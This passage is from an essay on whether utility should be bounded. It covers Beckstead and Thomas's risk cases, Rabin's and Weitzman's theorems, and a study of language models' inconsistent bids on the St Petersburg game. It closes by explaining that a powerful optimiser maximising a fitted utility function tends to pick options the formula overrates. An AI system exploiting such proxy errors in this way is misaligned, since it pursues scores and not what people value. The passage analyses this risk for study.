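Some people might endorse such a refusal for their own lives. In the survey by Hornsey and colleagues, the median respondent offered eternal youth wanted to live to 120, and might see little point in another nine thousand years. Someone who accepts Williams's argument about boredom might feel the same way. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that extra happy years have bounded value, but they think a bound is even less plausible for many other goods.

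*Summary*, Francis's short account of Beckstead and Thomas's paper, changes the tickets so that each one saves ten times as many people as the last, with a tiny extra risk of failure. Every trade then makes the expected number of lives saved almost ten times larger, and Francis thinks it is clearly morally better to take another ticket, however many one has already taken. It is hard to justify not saving a billion people in order to spare the first hundred million a tiny extra risk.

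Beckstead and Thomas use a case in which the possible loss is small to answer the reply that even a small risk is serious when so much is at stake. Suppose a machine has a 10 per cent chance of being activated, and will save 1,000 people if it is. An engineer can adjust it to save 10,000 instead, but it then has a 1 per cent chance of a fault that reduces the number to 999. A second adjustment raises the usual number to 100,000 but lowers the number saved if there is a fault to 998.

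Each adjustment multiplies the number of people the machine saves by ten, unless the machine has a fault, in which case it saves one fewer person. The fault has a total probability of one in a thousand. After 1,000 adjustments, the machine saves 10^1,003 people, or nobody if it has the fault. Anyone who approves of every adjustment must prefer a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10^1,003 people to a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000.

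A bounded utility function can rule out very attractive adjustments. With u = 1 − exp(−lives/1,000,000), the engineer should make the first five adjustments but refuse the sixth, which would raise the number of people the machine usually saves from 100 million to a billion. The only downside of the sixth is that the machine would save 994 people instead of 995 if it had the fault. Refusing seems plainly wrong, and caution about an enormous payoff can't explain it, because only one life is at risk.

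Nor does the objection depend on small probabilities. In another of Beckstead and Thomas's cases, a fair coin decides between a very long happy life and a short period of misery:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10^10 happy years | 1 hour of misery |
| B | 10^80 happy years | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

If the value of 10 billion years is close enough to the ceiling, the extra years in B are worth less than avoiding one second of misery, so A is better.

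A floor on utility is even harder to defend. If the badness of suffering is 1 − exp(−years/100), a thousand years of certain suffering has a badness of 0.99995, while a 99.9 per cent chance of 10^80 years has an expected badness of 0.999. A person with this function should take the gamble for its 0.1 per cent chance of avoiding suffering altogether. Almost nobody would endorse that choice, whereas refusing the devil's fourth trade is at least understandable.

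### How distant lives can affect decisions

If the value of the whole world has a ceiling, the value of an extra life depends on how close the world already is to that ceiling. Suppose the value of all the happy lives that ever exist is 1 − exp(−lives/100 billion). If we learn that another trillion people lived happily in a distant galaxy, the value of each extra life falls by a factor of about 22,000. Beckstead and Thomas find it absurd that greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people could become trivial because things went well in remote galaxies long ago.

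*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) likewise argues that anyone who refuses to be reckless must let their rankings depend on events they can't affect, including events in ancient Egypt. But a fall in the value of every life doesn't have to change any decision, because the best option stays the best if the value of each option shrinks by the same factor. Whether distant lives change decisions therefore depends on the shape of the utility curve.

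Suppose someone can create 100 billion happy lives for certain or take an even chance of creating a trillion. With u = x/(100 + x), where x is the total number of happy lives in billions, the sure option has an expected utility of 0.50 and the gamble 0.45. If a trillion happy people have already lived in a distant galaxy, the expected utilities become 0.917 for the sure option and 0.931 for the gamble, so learning about those people would reverse the decision.

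A bounded utility function can satisfy what Wilkinson calls Background Independence, the principle that known facts about unaffected lives never change a ranking. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, uses one such function, the exponential curve −2^(−n), where n is the number of happy lives. Adding a known number of distant lives, m, multiplies the value of every option by 2^(−m), which leaves their order unchanged.

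An upper bound on value causes a problem when we add unhappy lives. With such a bound, the curve relating value to the number of happy lives has to bend, so that one happy life for certain is better than an even chance of two or none. Background Independence requires the same preference when we add the same distant unhappy lives to every outcome, because they must not affect the choice either. The curve therefore keeps bending as it enters negative values, and it falls without limit.

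Russell proves more generally that, under some further assumptions, anyone who satisfies Background Independence must be reckless about good outcomes or about bad ones. Someone who wants a ceiling but no floor can accept this result, and the last section suggested that many people want this.

**Uncertain distant lives.** Even the exponential curve can give strange advice when a distant event is uncertain and connected with the options here. Beckstead and Thomas describe cases of this kind. In the following example, value is 1 − exp(−lives/1 billion), and the columns show three possible states of the world:

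| | 50% | 0.1% | 49.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives created here by X | 1 trillion | 0 | 0 |
| Lives created here by Y | 0 | 10 billion | 0 |
| Lives in a distant galaxy, whatever we do | 10 billion | 0 | 0 |

Compared with Y, X is 500 times as likely to succeed and would create 100 times as many lives. If we leave out the distant galaxy, X is worth 0.5 and Y only 0.001. If we include it, X is still worth 0.5 but Y is worth 0.501. Y is now better because X succeeds only when the galaxy has already brought the world's value close to its ceiling, where an extra trillion lives adds almost nothing.

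The example depends on the distant galaxy flourishing in exactly the state in which X succeeds. With the exponential curve, an uncertain number of distant happy lives does not change the ranking of the options if that number is independent of their outcomes. Ordinary decisions seldom depend on the same chance event as the fate of another galaxy.

Beckstead and Thomas give a more natural case. In a utopia, good records show that past generations also lived well, but historians can't rule out a conspiracy theory that someone faked the records to hide a terrible past. One policy helps everyone alive if the records are true. Another helps only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true.

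Suppose a conspiracy theory says that the historical records are false and the past was terrible. On a bounded view, an extra benefit is worth more if the theory is true, because a world with a terrible past is much further from the ceiling. Suppose the benefit is worth e^(−1) if the theory is true and e^(−20) if it is false. If the theory has a probability of one in a million, helping one person only if it is true is better than helping 178 people only if it is false. People often favour a bound because they want to avoid staking everything on unlikely theories, but in this case a bounded view favours doing so.

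Wilkinson also considers distant facts that people could investigate, such as how well people lived in the ancient Indus Valley. The argument from these facts relies on stochastic dominance. One prospect stochastically dominates another if, for every level of value, it is at least as likely to turn out that good or better, and for some level it is more likely. Almost every decision theory implies that we should prefer the dominant prospect.

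As Russell reconstructs the argument, someone who rejects recklessness will in some cases find a risky option no better than a safe one. Once we add the unknown value of lives in the ancient Indus Valley to both options, the risky one stochastically dominates the safe one, so the person must prefer it. But if Background Independence holds, they also know that they would stop preferring it as soon as they learned how those people had lived, whatever the answer was. Wilkinson thinks it would be absurd to need years of research before making a judgement that one already knows the research will support.

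The argument works only if the ancient lives have some chance of being extremely good and some chance of being extremely bad. It also needs a principle Russell calls Negative Reflection: if one option would be no better than another whatever we learned, it is no better now. Russell shows that this principle, together with stochastic dominance, rules out recklessness, so the principle can't support an argument for recklessness.

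If one of two independent St Petersburg-style games has slightly larger prizes, it stochastically dominates the other, so it is better. But a reckless person who learns which prize it will pay will then prefer the other game, because they prefer an unplayed game of this kind to any single prize. This happens whatever the prize is, which violates Negative Reflection.

Russell finds a similar problem with the idea that distant lives should never affect a ranking, even when their number is uncertain. Suppose game W creates two lives with probability 1/2, four with probability 1/4, eight with probability 1/8 and so on. Games X and Y each create one life with probability 1/2, three with probability 1/4, seven with probability 1/8 and so on, so W is better than either.

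Suppose an extra coin toss decides how X and Y turn out. On heads, X creates one life and Y creates one less than twice the number W creates. On tails, they swap. These rules give X and Y the right probabilities, and together X and Y always create twice as many lives as W. W here and a matching W far away therefore create the same total number of lives as X here and Y far away, whatever happens. Yet if distant lives never mattered, the pair of Ws would be better.

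If only the number of lives matters, even someone with unbounded utility has to let distant events affect some rankings. This weakens the objection to a bound but doesn't remove it, because Russell's counterexample requires games with infinitely many possible outcomes, while a bounded function can produce strange rankings in cases with only three. Beckstead and Thomas could limit their principle to finite cases, though Russell sees no obvious reason why distant lives should be irrelevant only in those cases.

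One bounded view makes distant lives irrelevant in every case by giving each region of the universe its own limit and adding the results. If two galaxies each have a value of 1 − exp(−lives/1 billion), what happens in one never changes the best choice in the other. But 20 billion people in one galaxy are then worth about 1, and moving half of them to an empty galaxy raises the total to about 2, even if nobody's life improves. After the move, no number of extra lives in one galaxy could make up for the loss of the 10 billion in the other. The total is also unbounded again if the number of galaxies has no limit.

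### Bounding the universe or the difference people make

Forethought points out another problem with capping the value of the whole universe. The universe is probably so large, with so many other civilisations in it, that humanity can change its total value only slightly. A smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch, so a bounded function would be almost linear over the range that people can affect.

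Suppose value is x/(10 billion + x), where x is the number of happy lives. If there are no other lives, a guaranteed 10 billion is worth 0.5, and a 10 per cent chance of 200 billion is worth less than 0.1. If 10^15 happy people already live elsewhere, the gamble adds almost exactly twice as much expected value as the guaranteed option, nearly the same ratio as under linear utility. Someone who adopted this function in order to refuse Pascal's mugging would therefore find it little help unless the mugger promised far more than 10^15 lives.

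But Forethought's conclusion doesn't hold for every curve. An exponential curve has the same curvature relative to its slope at every point. If its scale were 10 billion lives, the existence of 10^15 lives elsewhere would divide the value of everything people do by e^100,000 but wouldn't make them any more willing to gamble. An exponential curve is almost linear for human choices only if its scale is much larger than anything people can achieve.

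Bounding the difference that humanity makes, instead of the value of the universe, avoids this for any curve. People can then ignore how many civilisations exist elsewhere. The bound must also be low enough for humanity to get close to it, or utility will again be almost linear over the outcomes humans choose between.

The cost is that such views violate stochastic dominance. In the example below, the three states are equally likely, and the numbers are millions of happy lives:

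| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives if we do nothing | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Lives if we act | 21 | 0 | 10 |
| Difference we make | +21 | −10 | −10 |

Suppose that if we do nothing, there is an equal chance that 0, 10 or 20 million people will live, and if we act, an equal chance that 0, 10 or 21 million will. Acting is better by stochastic dominance. But suppose also that acting leads to 21 million lives rather than 0 in one state, 0 rather than 10 million in a second, and 10 million rather than 20 million in a third. If we value a difference of d million lives in each state at d/(10 + |d|), the gain in the first state is worth 0.68 and the losses in the other two are worth −0.5 each, so we should do nothing.

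In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue that this kind of caution conflicts with benevolence, which they understand as wanting the world to be better. They also show that it can defeat a goal everyone shares. Suppose each of 1,000 people can either save one life for certain or take an independent 1 per cent chance of saving 1,000. If they all want to be fairly sure of making a difference themselves, they choose the certain option and save 1,000 lives in total. If they all gambled, they would save 10,000 on average, with about a 99.95 per cent chance of saving more than 1,000.

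A person might still care about making a difference for its own sake, perhaps because it gives their life meaning. But this is something they want for themselves, and it is a poor reason to think the value of other people's lives is bounded.

### Limiting goods and bads separately or together

A bounded view also needs a rule for combining good and bad things. The rule can limit total good and total bad separately and then subtract the bad from the good, or it can subtract first and limit the result.

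The two methods can disagree even in small cases. Forethought compares a future that has 10 units of good and 1 of bad with a future that has 5 units of good and no bad. Suppose the limiting function is x/(1 + |x|):

| Future | Separate limits | Joint limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 good, 1 bad | 10/11 − 1/2 = 0.41 | 9/10 = 0.90 |
| 5 good, 0 bad | 5/6 = 0.83 | 5/6 = 0.83 |

With separate limits on good and bad, the future with no bad is better, because the first unit of bad counts for much more than the last five units of good. With a joint limit, the larger future is better.

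Forethought considers separate limits on goods and bads more natural, but they make the value of a vast future depend on its being almost entirely free of bads. Suppose the limits are 1 and −1, the common-sense utopia (the happy future confined to our solar system) is worth 0.8, and an equal amount of bad is worth −0.8. If people settle all 10^22 stars within reach and use them well, except that one part in 10^22 is bad, the goods are worth almost 1 and the single star's worth of bads takes away 0.8. The whole future is then worth about 0.2, much less than the small utopia.

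If badness has no limit, the result is even more extreme. Suppose each star's worth of bad things subtracts another 0.8. Two such stars would outweigh all the good around the others, and the future would be worse than extinction. Some people think no amount of happiness can make up for terrible suffering, but they would reach that view by thinking about suffering. Many others who find a ceiling on happiness attractive would reject it.

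A joint limit avoids this problem with one bad star, but Forethought finds that it makes value too sensitive to small changes. If a million galaxies are full of bad things and there is just enough good elsewhere to balance them exactly, the net value is zero, the same as extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star then raises the value to 80 per cent of the maximum.

### Judgements that no function fits

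Most people judge each trade of the devil's tickets to be an improvement, but judge the last ticket to be worse than the first. No utility function can agree with all of these judgements, because if every trade raises expected utility, the last ticket has a higher expected utility than the first. Choosing a different utility function can change which judgement a person has to overrule, but they will always have to overrule at least one.

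People might be wrong to reject the last ticket. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that intuition may be unreliable because nobody can grasp a payoff as large as 10^50,000 years. In real life, someone offered such a ticket would also suspect a trick or doubt their own sanity, and these doubts are hard to put aside in a thought experiment.

But we have a similar reason to distrust people's approval of each trade. A cut of 0.1 per cent feels like nothing, just as the difference between 2,000 and 200,000 birds did in the study by Desvousges and colleagues, so people may approve of a trade without weighing the cut at all.

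Recklessness also leads to trouble if infinite payoffs are possible. A reckless person would give up any certain finite life for a tiny chance of some much longer one. An infinite happy life is better than that longer one, so they should also give up the certain life for the same tiny chance of living happily forever. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who are nearly sure that infinite value is impossible and must divide their resources between building a utopia and looking for a way to achieve infinite value. If they were reckless, they would probably spend nearly everything on the search until they were certain it was hopeless.

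Russell finds all the consistent positions strange and thinks it is too early to be confident in any of them. For a person's own life, a bound conflicts with few firm beliefs, since many people might be content to stop at 1,000 years. For other people's lives and for suffering, it conflicts with judgements that seem much harder to give up, such as that saving 900 million more people is worth a small risk to one. A utility function fitted only to people's views on single trades would therefore probably be unbounded, while one fitted to their views on the first and last tickets would probably be bounded.

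## Fitting a utility function to ordinary cases and extending it

Most judgements researchers can collect from people involve far smaller stakes than the devil's tickets, and bounded and unbounded functions can fit these judgements equally well. The modeller's choice of formula therefore determines what the fitted function implies about extreme cases.

### Two curves that agree on ordinary choices

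Here are two utility functions for saving x lives. The first has no upper limit, and the second can never exceed a million.

| Lives saved | u = x | u = 10^6 × (1 − exp(−x/10^6)) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 99.995 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,950 |
| 1 million | 1 million | 632,121 |
| 1 billion | 1 billion | 1 million |

The two functions differ by 0.005 per cent at 100 lives and by a factor of a thousand at a billion lives. Suppose we ask people to choose between saving 50 lives for certain and a gamble that saves 100 lives with probability p and otherwise saves nobody. Someone with the linear function is indifferent when p is 50 per cent, and someone with the bounded function is indifferent when p is 50.00125 per cent. If each answer had a random error of about one percentage point, we would need roughly 2.6 million answers to detect the difference.

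Now suppose the choice is between saving a million lives for certain and a 1 in 100 chance of saving a billion. With the linear function, the gamble is worth ten times as much as the sure option. With the bounded function, the sure option is worth 63 times as much as the gamble.

Perfect data on ordinary cases would not settle whether utility is bounded either. Suppose we knew a person's exact utility for every number of lives saved up to 100. We could extend the curve beyond 100 in a straight line, which makes utility unbounded, or let its slope shrink exponentially, which makes it bounded. Both extensions imply the same choice in every gamble that saves at most 100 people. We can also put the bound at any height above the utility of saving 100 lives by changing how fast the slope shrinks, so the data don't determine how high a bound would be. The surveys of happiness and income had the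 same problem.

We could ask people about larger numbers, but their judgements become less reliable as the numbers grow, as the bird study and the devil's tickets showed. The alternative is to assume that some pattern in ordinary choices continues at every scale. Economists have done this with attitudes to risk, and the results are absurd in opposite directions.

### Rabin's theorem

Many people would turn down a coin toss that costs them $100 on tails and pays $110 on heads. Economists usually explain this caution by assuming that each extra dollar adds less utility as a person gets wealthier. In *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000), Matthew Rabin proved that this explanation implies implausibly extreme caution about large bets.

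Let u(w) be the utility of having total wealth w, and let u′(w) be the marginal utility of a dollar at that wealth. If someone with wealth w refuses the coin toss, losing $100 must cost them at least as much utility as gaining $110 would add:

u(w) − u(w − 100) ≥ u(w + 110) − u(w)

Because the curve flattens, each of the 100 dollars they could lose is worth at most u′(w − 100), and each of the 110 dollars they could gain is worth at least u′(w + 110). It follows that

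110 × u′(w + 110) ≤ 100 × u′(w − 100)

So marginal utility falls to at most 10/11 of its value over a stretch of $210. If the person refuses the bet at every level of wealth, the same fall happens over each further $210.

Safra and Segal (2006), in *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories*, add up these steps to find a limit. Measure utility in units of what one more dollar adds now. The next $210 adds at most 210 units, the $210 after that at most 210 × 10/11, and so on:

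210 × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + ...) = 210 × 11 = 2,310

No amount of money can add more than 2,310 units of utility, so utility is bounded above. The bound is very low. After a gain of $21,000, one more dollar adds less than 1/13,000 of the utility it adds now.

Losing $2,310 lowers a person's utility by at least 2,310 units, because each dollar they already have is worth at least as much to them as the next one. They should therefore refuse an even chance of losing $2,310 or gaining any amount, however large. With a tighter calculation, Rabin and the economist Richard Thaler found that a possible loss of $1,000 is enough to make the person refuse.

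The small bet does not have to be unattractive at every level of wealth. Safra and Segal report or derive these consequences for people who refuse it over a limited range:

| Where the person refuses the $100/$110 bet | What they must also refuse |
|---|---|
| All wealth levels below $300,000 | At $290,000, an even chance of losing $2,000 or gaining $12 million |
| From current wealth to $20,000 above it | An even chance of losing $3,450 or gaining $10 million |
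| From current wealth to $20,000 above it | Paying four cents for a 1 in 100,000 chance of $10 million |
| From current wealth to $30,000 below it | A gamble that pays $1 million 1,699 times in 1,700 and otherwise costs $30,000 |

The ticket in the third row has an expected payout of $100. Someone who would not pay four cents for it is much more averse to long shots than Pascal needed to be to refuse the mugger.

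These figures are very sensitive to the size of the small bet, and a difference of nine dollars in the fitted bet changes the implied loss about a thousandfold. The argument is much weaker for a person who refuses to risk $100 to gain $101 but would accept for a somewhat larger gain. If they refuse over a range of $20,000, it implies only that they must turn down an even chance of losing $3.7 million or gaining $10 million, which most people would turn down anyway.

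Rabin's theorem is a poor argument for bounded utility, because people who refuse the small bet would gladly accept most of the large bets that the theorem implies they would refuse. Either they don't refuse the small bet at as many levels of wealth as the theorem assumes, or their refusal shouldn't be represented by a utility curve that flattens as total wealth grows.

Someone with logarithmic utility refuses the small bet only if their wealth is below $1,100. With u = −1/w, another curve that economists often use, the threshold is $2,200. A student with $1,000 who refuses the bet could therefore have logarithmic utility, which is unbounded. The theorem's conclusion depends on assuming that the student would still refuse when rich. The economists Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Roberto Serrano object to this assumption, arguing that ordinary degrees of risk aversion imply that people should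 start accepting the bet once they are wealthy enough.

Safra and Segal reply that ranges of wealth below $40,000 are enough for absurd results, and it is less plausible that people's attitude to the bet changes over so short a range. But nobody has observed one person's choices across even that range. Cox and Sadiraj (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Expected Utility Theory*, point out that experimenters can't vary a person's actual wealth at will, and that comparing rich and poor people mixes differences in wealth with differences in temperament.

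Many people are cautious even when the stakes are small. Cox and Sadiraj cite an experiment by Charles Holt and Susan Laury in which 81 per cent of 175 subjects chose cautiously between small lotteries, even though they could not lose money in any of them.

**Gains and losses instead of total wealth.** The axioms of expected utility theory don't specify what the prizes are. Rabin's theorem assumes they are levels of total wealth, and Cox and Sadiraj show that it fails if they are gains and losses relative to the person's current wealth. One of their examples is a utility function that follows √(200 + y) for changes y between −$100 and $100 and continues as a straight line on each side, steeper for losses than for gains.

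Someone with this function refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, however rich they are, but accepts an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $1,700. Utility has no ceiling or floor because the outer parts of the curve are straight lines. The same refusals implied a ceiling of 2,310 when utility was a function of total wealth rather than of changes in wealth.

Rabin and Thaler also think that people judge risks by gains and losses. They attribute the refusals of small gambles to loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one likes an equal gain, and to a habit of considering each gamble by itself. They take this to refute expected utility theory, but Cox and Sadiraj consider it compatible with the axioms.

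If utility is measured from a person's present position, so that only gains and losses matter, the person should put the same amount into risky investments whether they own $10,000 or $10 million. Cox and Sadiraj find this implausible and propose a function of both starting wealth and the change in wealth. Anyone using such a function to represent human values also has to decide where the starting point is. Someone who wins $1 million on Monday and loses half of it on Tuesday has gained $500,000 since Sunday but lost $500,000 since Monday.

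Safra and Segal prove similar results for several rival theories that rank gambles by final wealth, provided that preferences change smoothly, so giving up expected utility is not enough to escape the theorem. Preferences with a kink can escape it. In one of their examples, a person counts each dollar above a gamble's certainty equivalent half as much as a dollar below it. This person refuses any 50-50 bet that risks $100 to gain less than $200, but accepts any 50-50 bet whose possible gain is more than twice the possible loss.

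### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Rabin's theorem makes people too cautious by putting a very low ceiling on the value of wealth. The economist Martin Weitzman found a case in which a standard formula has no floor, so that an unlikely catastrophe outweighs everything else. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, uses the power function

U(C) = C^(1−η) / (1 − η),

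where C is consumption, the goods and services that people use, and today's level is 1. The number η, called relative risk aversion, sets how sharply the curve bends. Weitzman takes 2 as a plausible value, which gives U = −1/C. This is the −1/w curve from the discussion of Rabin's theorem, now used for a whole society.

The function never rises above zero, but it falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Utility falls by one unit when consumption is cut from 1 to 1/2 and by two units when it is cut from 1/2 to 1/4, and the drop doubles with each further halving.

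Weitzman asks how much consumption people today should give up to provide one certain extra unit in the future. The answer depends on the expected marginal utility of future consumption. If future consumption is C = e^y, and y follows a normal distribution whose spread we know, then the probability of a disaster falls quickly enough with its severity that expected marginal utility is finite.

But we have to estimate the spread from limited evidence, and it might be larger than it looks. After averaging over the possible spreads, y follows a heavy-tailed distribution called Student's t, under which the chance of a disaster shrinks only as a power of its size. Marginal utility meanwhile grows exponentially. The table assumes η = 2 and a likelihood proportional to |y|^−10:

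| y | Consumption compared with today | Relative likelihood | Marginal utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.7 per cent | 10^−7 | 22,000 | 0.002 |
| −10 | 0.005 per cent | 10^−10 | 5 × 10^8 | 0.05 |
| −20 | 2 billionths | 10^−13 | 2 × 10^17 | 23,000 |
| −50 | 2 × 10^−22 | 10^−17 | 3 × 10^43 | 3 × 10^26 |

The products grow without limit, so the expected value is infinite. More evidence makes the likelihood shrink faster, perhaps as |y|^−100 instead of |y|^−10, but an exponential eventually overtakes any power. Weitzman calls this result the dismal theorem. With η = 2, the expected loss of utility is also infinite.

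To illustrate the danger, Weitzman estimated a 5 per cent chance of more than 10°C of warming within about two centuries and a 1 per cent chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures extremely crude, and the theorem does not depend on them.

The infinity comes from outcomes in which people consume at most a billionth of what they do now. Nobody could survive on that, and we can't learn from anyone's choices how much worse a billionth is than a millionth. Economists chose the power function because it is convenient at ordinary levels of consumption.

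Weitzman makes the answer finite by assuming that people die when consumption falls below a level D, and by giving death a utility of 0. For η = 2, the utility of consuming C, where C is above D, is 1/D − 1/C, so utility is now bounded between 0 and 1/D.

Weitzman sets D using λ, a number based on how much extra consumption people demand for accepting a risk of death. If λ is 100, someone wants 1 per cent more consumption in return for a 1 in 10,000 risk. For η = 2, D = 1/(1 + λ). Studies of individuals suggest λ is around 100, but Weitzman thinks it should be much larger when the whole of civilisation is at stake.

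In one of his examples, λ is 1,000 and there is a 0.5 per cent chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. Society should then give up about 83 per cent of its consumption to remove the risk. The same formula gives very different answers for other values of λ:

| λ | Lowest survivable consumption | Share of consumption worth giving up |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 per cent of today's | 33 per cent |
| 1,000 | 0.1 per cent | 83 per cent |
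| 10,000 | 0.01 per cent | 98 per cent |

For any fixed λ, enough evidence about the climate would make the remote disasters too unlikely to matter. But however much evidence we have, a large enough λ makes them dominate again. Weitzman therefore thinks that a bound removes the infinity without solving the problem, because the answer depends on λ, which nobody knows how to measure.

**Extending the damage curve.** Climate economists also extend a formula for how much warming reduces consumption. Many multiply consumption by 1/(1 + aT²), where T is the warming in degrees and a is fitted to an estimate of the loss at two or three degrees. Weitzman prefers exp(−bT²) at high temperatures. If we fit both to a loss of 2 per cent at 2.5°C, the first gives a loss of 25 per cent at 10°C and 57 per cent at 20°C, while the second gives 28 and 73 per cent. He remarks that almost any formula can fit the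 assumed damage from mild warming.

In *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, Millner (2013) works out when the two extended curves produce an infinite loss. Suppose that the likelihood of warming T falls as T^−2, as one simple climate model suggests, and that consumption falls as T^−γ at high temperatures. Expected utility is finite only if γ × (η − 1) is less than 1. This requires η to be below 1.5 with the usual γ of 2, and below 1.15 with Weitzman's later estimate of 6.7. Whether the expected loss is finite therefore depends on exponents that describe temperatures no society has experienced.

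### Bounded answers to the dismal theorem

Nordhaus (2010) stresses that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on uncertainty and risk aversion. Some critics reject the heavy tails, which depend on how Weitzman represents ignorance about the spread. Millner notes that another standard method, which picks the least committal distribution, would make the tails thin. Other critics point out that physics may limit how much the planet can warm by any given date. Millner replies that consumption could reach zero at some finite temperature, in which case even a tiny chance of reaching that temperature makes the expected loss infinite if η is at least 1.

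Another objection is that Weitzman measured the value of the first extra unit of future consumption, and an infinite value for that unit does not mean that people today should give up everything. If they could set aside some amount with certainty, future consumption could never fall below that amount, and the value of a further unit would be finite. Millner accepts this reasoning but doubts that anyone can guarantee consumption in a climate catastrophe. He finds the objections to the utility function more convincing.

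In *Bliss, Catastrophe, and Rational Policy*, Arrow and Priebsch keep the heavy tails and bound utility both above and below. A power function can't have both bounds because its relative risk aversion, η, is the same at every level of consumption. Its utility has no lower bound if η is 1 or more and no upper bound if η is 1 or less. For a function to have both bounds, relative risk aversion must be lower near zero consumption than at very high consumption. Arrow suggested in 1965 that relative risk aversion does rise with wealth.

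Such a function makes every expected loss finite, but it does not always make Weitzman's price finite, because a function can have a lower bound and still be infinitely steep there. The square root of consumption, for instance, is never below zero, but its slope grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Heavy tails can then make expected marginal utility infinite.

Millner avoids both infinities with a family of functions that in effect add a constant to consumption before applying the power formula. With η = 2, some examples are:

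| Utility function | Loss if consumption halves | Loss if consumption falls to zero |
|---|---|---|
| −1/C | 1 | Infinite |
| −1/(C + 0.001) | 0.997 | 999 |
| −1/(C + 0.01) | 0.971 | 99 |

Millner finds that, over a plausible range of parameters, the extreme tails then have little effect on climate policy. But the table shows how hard it would be to determine the constant from ordinary choices. The two bounded functions differ by less than 3 per cent in the utility lost by halving consumption, which would be a terrible depression, but by a factor of ten in the utility lost by losing everything.

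A bound is easier to accept here than it was for suffering, because a person can't consume less than nothing and can die only once. The harm from the end of civilisation is harder to estimate, since it depends on the value of all the lives that would otherwise have been lived. Surveys of how people trade pay against risks at work can't measure the value of those lives.

Millner shows that combining people's utility functions can also produce a social welfare function with no lower limit, even if each person's utility has one, because some people's limits may be far lower than others'. The most risk-averse people can then determine how society values a catastrophe, even if they are a vanishingly small part of the population. Any actual population is finite, so the total would be finite too, but a few people could still dominate it.

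### Language models and the St Petersburg game

In each of these cases, economists chose a formula and could see what it implied. A language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text, can imitate people's answers without anyone writing down a utility function. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this imitation extends from the St Petersburg game to variations on it.

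They asked 28 models for the most they would pay to play the version that starts at $2. The models came out between December 2024 and April 2026 and ranged from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 to small open models such as Qwen3-8B. The researchers excluded models that could not work out the game's expected value. They asked each question 10 times at temperature 0 and 30 times at temperature 0.7 (a higher temperature makes answers more random), and took the median. The models had to reply with a single number, and most had step-by-step reasoning switched off.

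The models' bids looked similar to human bids. At temperature 0.7, 26 of the 28 models gave a finite bid, and the median across models was $10. At temperature 0, 25 gave a finite bid, and the median was $20. Most bids stayed finite even when the researchers told the models to calculate the infinite expected value first.

Huang and colleagues then changed the game in four ways. The table gives the number of models whose answers went to a mathematical limit, including infinite bids:

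| Change to the game | Answer at the limit | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The game stops after 20 tosses | $21, the expected payout | 25 of 28 | 26 of 28 |
| The player has $10,000 and plays 100 times | $100 a game, the most they can afford | 15 of 28 | 13 of 28 |
| The player has $100 or $10,000 | All or nearly all of the money | 13 of 28 | 13 of 28 |
| The player has a low-, middle- or high-income job | An infinite bid | 0 of 28 | 0 of 28 |

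A player who pays $100 per game for 100 games will probably lose most of the money, because the average payout is about $8 per game by the formula given earlier for repeated play.

The 20-toss game is the most revealing because it never pays more than the original game and pays less if the first 20 tosses are all tails. Anyone who prefers more money to less should therefore bid at least as much for the original. Yet at temperature 0.7, at least half of the models bid $10 or less for the original, while all but two bid up to the limit for the shorter game. So at least a dozen models bid more for the worse game, which no utility function that rises with money, bounded or unbounded, can produce.

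Cramer's method fits the $10 bids well. If each dollar counts equally up to $512 and further dollars count for nothing, the original game is worth exactly $10. But the same function values the 20-toss game at $10, less than half of what most models offered. If we had seen only the $10 bids, we might have concluded that the models had a low bound on the utility of money.

Asking the models to imagine being human made their answers slightly more human-like. At temperature 0, the number of sets of answers that the researchers classed as human-like rose from 13 to 27, out of 112 sets covering 28 models and four changes. Another 73 sets kept the same classification, which was not human-like. The researchers also compared three Qwen models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. At temperature 0, tuning lowered 25 of 48 bids but moved only 10 of 42 sets of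 answers towards the human pattern. At temperature 0.7, the number of human-like sets fell from three to one.

The study had no human participants, and its standard for human-like answers is debatable. Models had to bid less for the 20-toss game than for the original, but Hayden and Platt found that ending the game early hardly changed people's bids, so many people might fail this test. Bids also had to rise with income, but someone who bids the median payout would offer the same amount whatever their job. Only four models at temperature 0 and six at temperature 0.7 met the income requirement, which may understate how many answered as people would. The inconsistent bids for the original and 20-toss games are better evidence, because they are a mistake by any standard.

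Huang and colleagues can't say what causes the inconsistency. The original game may resemble a famous puzzle on which, according to many texts, people bid small amounts, while the 20-toss game may resemble an arithmetic exercise with one correct answer. A model trained on both kinds of text could reproduce each answer without valuing money consistently. In that case, we could not infer from its cautious $10 bid how it would treat a large prize in an unfamiliar gamble.

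## What a powerful optimiser does with the extended function

A fitted utility function can be badly wrong about extreme cases without doing harm, as long as people use it only to describe ordinary choices. The errors matter when an optimiser, a system that searches many options and picks the one that scores highest, uses the function to decide what to do. The system then maximises the function as a proxy for what people value.

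### How search finds the errors

A wider search finds options with higher scores, and many of these involve extreme amounts of something. People have judged few such options, so the scores come almost entirely from the formula the modeller chose, which ordinary data can't check. The optimiser picks the option with the highest score, whether it is really good or merely overrated. Overrated options are therefore more likely to win than underrated ones, even if the function's errors average out to zero.

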